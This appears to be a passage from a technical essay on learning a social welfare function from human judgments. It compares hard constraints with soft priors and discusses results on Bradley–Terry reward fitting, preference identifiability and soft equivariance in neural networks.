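A false constraint causes errors that more data cannot remove, and it distorts the parameters the learner can still adjust. Suppose a judge measures welfare as a weighted sum, with weights of 0.6 for Ana and 0.4 for Ben. If Ana has 4 and Ben has 9, welfare is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 9 = 6, so the judge finds this outcome as good as 6 for each. A learner restricted to power means with equal weights will fit p = 0, because √(4 × 9) is also 6. This fit misrepresents the judge's favouritism towards Ana as concern for the worse off. If Ana has 9 and Ben has 4, welfare is 7, and the same learner will fit a p of about 2.1, which would mean that the judge likes inequality.

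Comparing the constrained fit with an unconstrained one would reveal the problem in this example, since no single p fits both answers. But if Ana is worse off in all the recorded cases, p = 0 may fit them well enough to pass this check. A soft prior on the weights would allow for favouritism as an explanation.

Moral uncertainty is another reason to use a soft prior instead of a hard constraint. Someone who thinks equal weights are probably right, but is not sure, overstates their confidence by imposing them. But they can be unsure about a principle without having to learn it from a particular dataset. For example, they might be unsure whether children should count for more than adults and still think that clicks on a website don't settle the question. Such a person should use several versions of W, one for each view they take seriously, and check whether the best policy differs between them.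 They would then revise the probabilities of those views in response to moral arguments, not more answers from the judge.

### When fitting reverses a unanimous preference

In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved a result that seems to count against restricting the form of the learned function. They describe each response of a language model by a list of features and assume that each person ranks responses by a weighted sum of those features, using their own weights. The learner looks for a single set of weights to represent everyone. They show that if it does so by minimising the Bradley–Terry loss, or almost any other convex loss, the fitted reward can rank one response above another even when everyone prefers the second. This can happen even if the learner sees everyone's complete ranking.

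*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) gives an example that needs only one person, which we illustrate with our own numbers. Three responses have the features a = (1, 0), b = (0, 0) and c = (−0.1, 0.1). The person's weights are (0.5, 1), so they score a at 0.5, c at 0.05 and b at 0. Suppose the fitted weights must form a vector of length 1. The Bradley–Terry loss is then smallest at about (0.998, 0.055), which scores c at −0.09 and so ranks it below b. The loss falls when a preferred response leads by more, and the largest gains come from comparing a with the other two responses, because they are far from it. The fit therefore puts nearly all the available length into the first feature and misranks b and c, which are close together.

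With several people, the length needs no explicit limit. When people disagree, a large difference in score fits some of them well and others very badly, so the loss itself keeps the weights small. Hollender and Kraiczy show that the problem persists with more flexible functions. For polynomials of any fixed degree, and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two and suitably bounded parameters, they construct populations in which the best fit reverses a unanimous preference. In the polynomial case, two thirds of the people rank the responses in one order and one third in nearly the opposite order, agreeing only about a pair of almost identical responses. The disputed comparisons determine the shape of the polynomial, which slopes the wrong way between those two responses. If every response could have its own score, independent of the others, the Bradley–Terry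 fit would preserve unanimous preferences.

*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) points out an incorrect parameter value in Ge and colleagues' proof. The error does not affect the theorem. The proof uses the weights (1, 1) to represent the larger group, but these give the response (−ε, δε) a lower score than (0, 0) when it should be higher. Weights of (1, 2/δ) give the required order.

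The theorem concerns a reward that is linear in the features of responses, whereas an additive W is a sum over people's utilities. A learner that first estimates each person's utility and then adds the utilities with positive weights can never reverse a unanimous preference, because the sum rises whenever every term does. Likewise, in the linear model of Ge and colleagues, adding up the individuals' weight vectors gives a reward that respects unanimity. By Farkas's lemma, a standard result about linear inequalities, only sums with nonnegative weights respect unanimity for every possible pair of responses. The violations of unanimity come from fitting one reward to everybody's answers at once, so the theorem is a reason to impose additivity rather than relax it.

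Ge and colleagues' remedy is also a hard constraint. Their rule scores each response by how many others it beats in majority votes. It then fills the ranking from the top, each time choosing the highest-scoring response that some linear reward can place there without reversing a unanimous preference. They also found that imposing one principle can make a rule violate another. If a rule picks the linear ranking with the fewest disagreements with voters, and it produces the same ranking for two separate groups, it also produces that ranking for the combined group. The rule loses this property when it is forced to respect unanimous preferences.

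Nasipuri and colleagues combine the two approaches by imposing unanimity and consistent majority preferences strictly while treating linearity as soft. Each response gets a linear score plus an individual correction, and the method keeps the sum of the corrections' sizes small. New responses have no correction, so only the linear part can score them. A penalty λ therefore discourages the linear part from reversing the required comparisons. One of their examples shows why this penalty is necessary. Four responses have a single feature with values −3, −2, −1 and 60, and a voter ranks them −1, −2, 60, −3 from best to worst. The smallest corrections total 3.03, but the linear part then gets four of the six comparisons wrong. With λ = 30, the corrections rise to 4.95 and the errors fall to two.

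They tested the method on statements about political questions, with five people ranking four statements for each question. Its linear part reversed 1.39% of the required comparisons and 0.44% of the unanimous ones. The ordinary Bradley–Terry fit reversed 17.51% and 2.24%. These figures count errors on the comparisons used for fitting. Because there were 768 features and only 2,000 statements, they are weak evidence of how either method would rank new statements.

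Choosing the comparisons carefully can also restore unanimity. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that, under suitable assumptions, an ordinary linear fit respects unanimity if the differences between compared responses all have the same length and point equally often in every direction. This works because of the same symmetry that made it possible to average the changes people approve. The fitted weights point in the same direction as the sum of everyone's weights, each scaled to the same length. The fit can still go against majority preferences, and the result is just as hard to apply when the available options do not cover every direction.

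### Treating unequal judgments as bias

A learner can also keep equal weights in W and attribute unequal judgments to the judge's bias. In the example, we split the logarithm of the judge's apparent weight into a value t and a bias b. The answers determine only the sum t + b. If we require t = 0, then b = log 3. The learner then predicts the judge's answers accurately but still uses equal weights when it chooses a policy.

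The value can also have a soft prior. Suppose t has a standard deviation of 0.2, as before, and b has one of 0.6. With unlimited data, the model attributes 0.04/(0.04 + 0.36), or a tenth, of log 3 to t, so the posterior weight in W settles at 1.12 instead of rising to 3. A soft prior for equality can thus keep the weight near 1 despite plentiful biased data if the model allows for bias. But the one-tenth share comes entirely from the two standard deviations, not from the answers, so the learner would also attribute nine-tenths of a judge's sincere belief that Ana deserves more to bias.

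No analysis of the same answers can avoid this. Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function, which represents what they want, and a planner, which turns what they want into behaviour and contains all their biases. Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, since we can always suppose a planner that ignores the reward and produces that behaviour. The judge in the example would give the same answers if they believed Ana counts three times as much as Ben and had no bias, if they believed the two count equally and had a threefold bias in Ana's favour, or if they believed Ben counts three times as much as Ana and had a ninefold bias in Ana's favour.

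Preferring the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour is not enough to identify what they want. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. Reversing the signs of both leaves behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program, so simplicity cannot distinguish a person's goals from their exact opposite. The simplest explanations also include one in which the person wants nothing and one in which the person is perfectly rational and wants only to do whatever they in fact do. The explanation we would find reasonable is probably more complicated, because it has to state how strong each bias is and when it occurs. The argument for this last claim is informal, and the other results depend on using a reasonable programming language.

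Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions", which it cannot deduce from behaviour. They infer that people must already share such assumptions, because people often agree about when someone else is being irrational. Equal weights in W would be one such assumption. The theorem is therefore compatible with keeping W equal, but the rest then counts as bias because of that choice, not because of the data. That label can be wrong, for example when a judge gives a disabled patient's claim three times the usual weight because the patient needs the treatment more. The extra weight belongs in the patient's utility, not in t or b, and a learner that treats it as bias will harmfully fail to account for the need.

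### Evidence from machine learning

Machine-learning researchers have compared hard and soft assumptions most thoroughly for physical symmetries. If we rotate a system of moving objects, a network's prediction of their motion should rotate in the same way. This property is called equivariance. Anonymity is also a symmetry, but it involves swapping people rather than rotating objects.

In *Residual Pathway Priors for Soft Equivariance Constraints*, Finzi, Benton and Wilson (2021) turn a hard symmetry constraint into a soft one by making each layer of a network the sum of two parts. One part respects the symmetry exactly, and the other is unconstrained but has a much tighter prior around zero. They say the same procedure works for other restrictions, including linearity. In their experiments, the soft networks matched the strictly symmetric ones when the symmetry was exact and performed better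 when it was only approximate. A social utility function built this way would be the sum of an anonymous function and a small term that may depend on people's identities.

Soft methods do not produce exact symmetry by themselves. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) reports that an unconstrained network trained on rotated copies of its data became as accurate as a symmetric one but never exactly symmetric. When the training data covered only some rotations, adding more data fixed neither its accuracy nor its asymmetry. By analogy, training W on every answer with the names swapped would reduce favouritism on average but would not rule it out, especially towards groups missing from the training data.

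Built-in assumptions can remain useful even with large amounts of data. Brehmer and colleagues (2024) tested this by training transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict collisions of rigid bodies. Networks with built-in symmetry needed fewer examples, though ordinary ones could close this gap if they trained on rotated copies of the examples for long enough. The symmetric networks still performed better at every computing budget tested. Andrew Gordon Wilson (2025) argues for generally using a flexible class of functions with a soft preference for simple ones, instead of excluding the rest. For example, a high-degree polynomial can fit simple data with a simple curve if the coefficients of higher powers are penalized more.

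Voting rules are closer to the problem of learning a social utility function. Hornischer and Terzopoulou trained neural networks to imitate well-known voting rules and found that even very accurate networks often violated the axioms those rules satisfy. Adding training examples that illustrated an axiom did not make the networks respect it more. Networks trained only to reduce axiom violations did much better, and often satisfied the axioms more fully than established rules do. Penalizing violations directly can therefore teach a model a principle that it would learn poorly from judgments alone, even good ones.

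This evidence is useful for judging accuracy and how much data and computation a method needs, but less useful for deciding which answers to believe. A physical simulation either has a symmetry or lacks it, and researchers score a network against what actually happens, so data that override a soft prior move the network closer to the truth. When a judge favours executives, there is no independent measurement of the correct weight to score the result against, and a learner that copied the favouritism would score better on a test using more of the same judge's answers. A soft prior also has less practical advantage here, because anonymity is much easier to build in exactly than a symmetry that holds only roughly in the world.

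### Treating each assumption separately

The case for imposing equal weights in W is strong for a public body, because the data are informative enough to override a soft prior and the known biases are ones such a body should not copy. The constraint should apply only to the weights, so that differences in need can still show up in the utilities. A soft prior, or none, is appropriate for a charity that deliberately gives its dispatchers more say than its donors, because the learner is supposed to find out the charity's judgments about weights.

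Additivity suits a soft prior better. The arguments about risk and unaffected people support it, but the preference for fair chances and some egalitarian judgments count against it on reflection, and a learner can ask questions that test it. Epstein and Segal's rule offers a convenient way to relax the plain sum for two people:

W = U_A + U_B + c U_A U_B,

where U_A and U_B are expected utilities and c = 0 gives the sum. A prior centred on c = 0 keeps the sum until judges consistently prefer a coin toss over giving the kidney directly to either patient. One part of additivity deserves to be strict: nobody's utility should have a negative weight, because then a gain for that person that harmed nobody could lower W.

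The analyst has to choose a common scale, whether it enters as a hard constraint or a soft prior. An analyst can state a rule for the units, such as range normalisation over a fixed list of outcomes, and repeat the calculation with other reasonable rules. If the best policy stays the same, the uncertainty about units does no harm. If it changes, collecting more choices of the same kind will not settle which rule to use, and a prior that averages over the rules makes the disagreement harder to see.

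A soft prior on utilities keeps any one individual from dominating the total more effectively than the example with weights would suggest. With the earlier normal prior, which has a standard deviation of 2, the estimated utility difference rises from 2.65 after ten identical choices to 4.5 after a hundred, 8.5 after ten thousand and 12.7 after a million. Someone who made a million identical choices therefore counts less than five times as much as someone who made ten. The prior continues to restrain the estimate because nearly certain choices give very little information about the size of a difference. It protects W from utility monsters created by estimation error, and a strict cap on each person's influence adds protection if someone may be manipulating the data. Such a cap is much harder to defend as a moral principle, because it would also limit the claim of a being whose suffering really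 was great enough to dominate the total.
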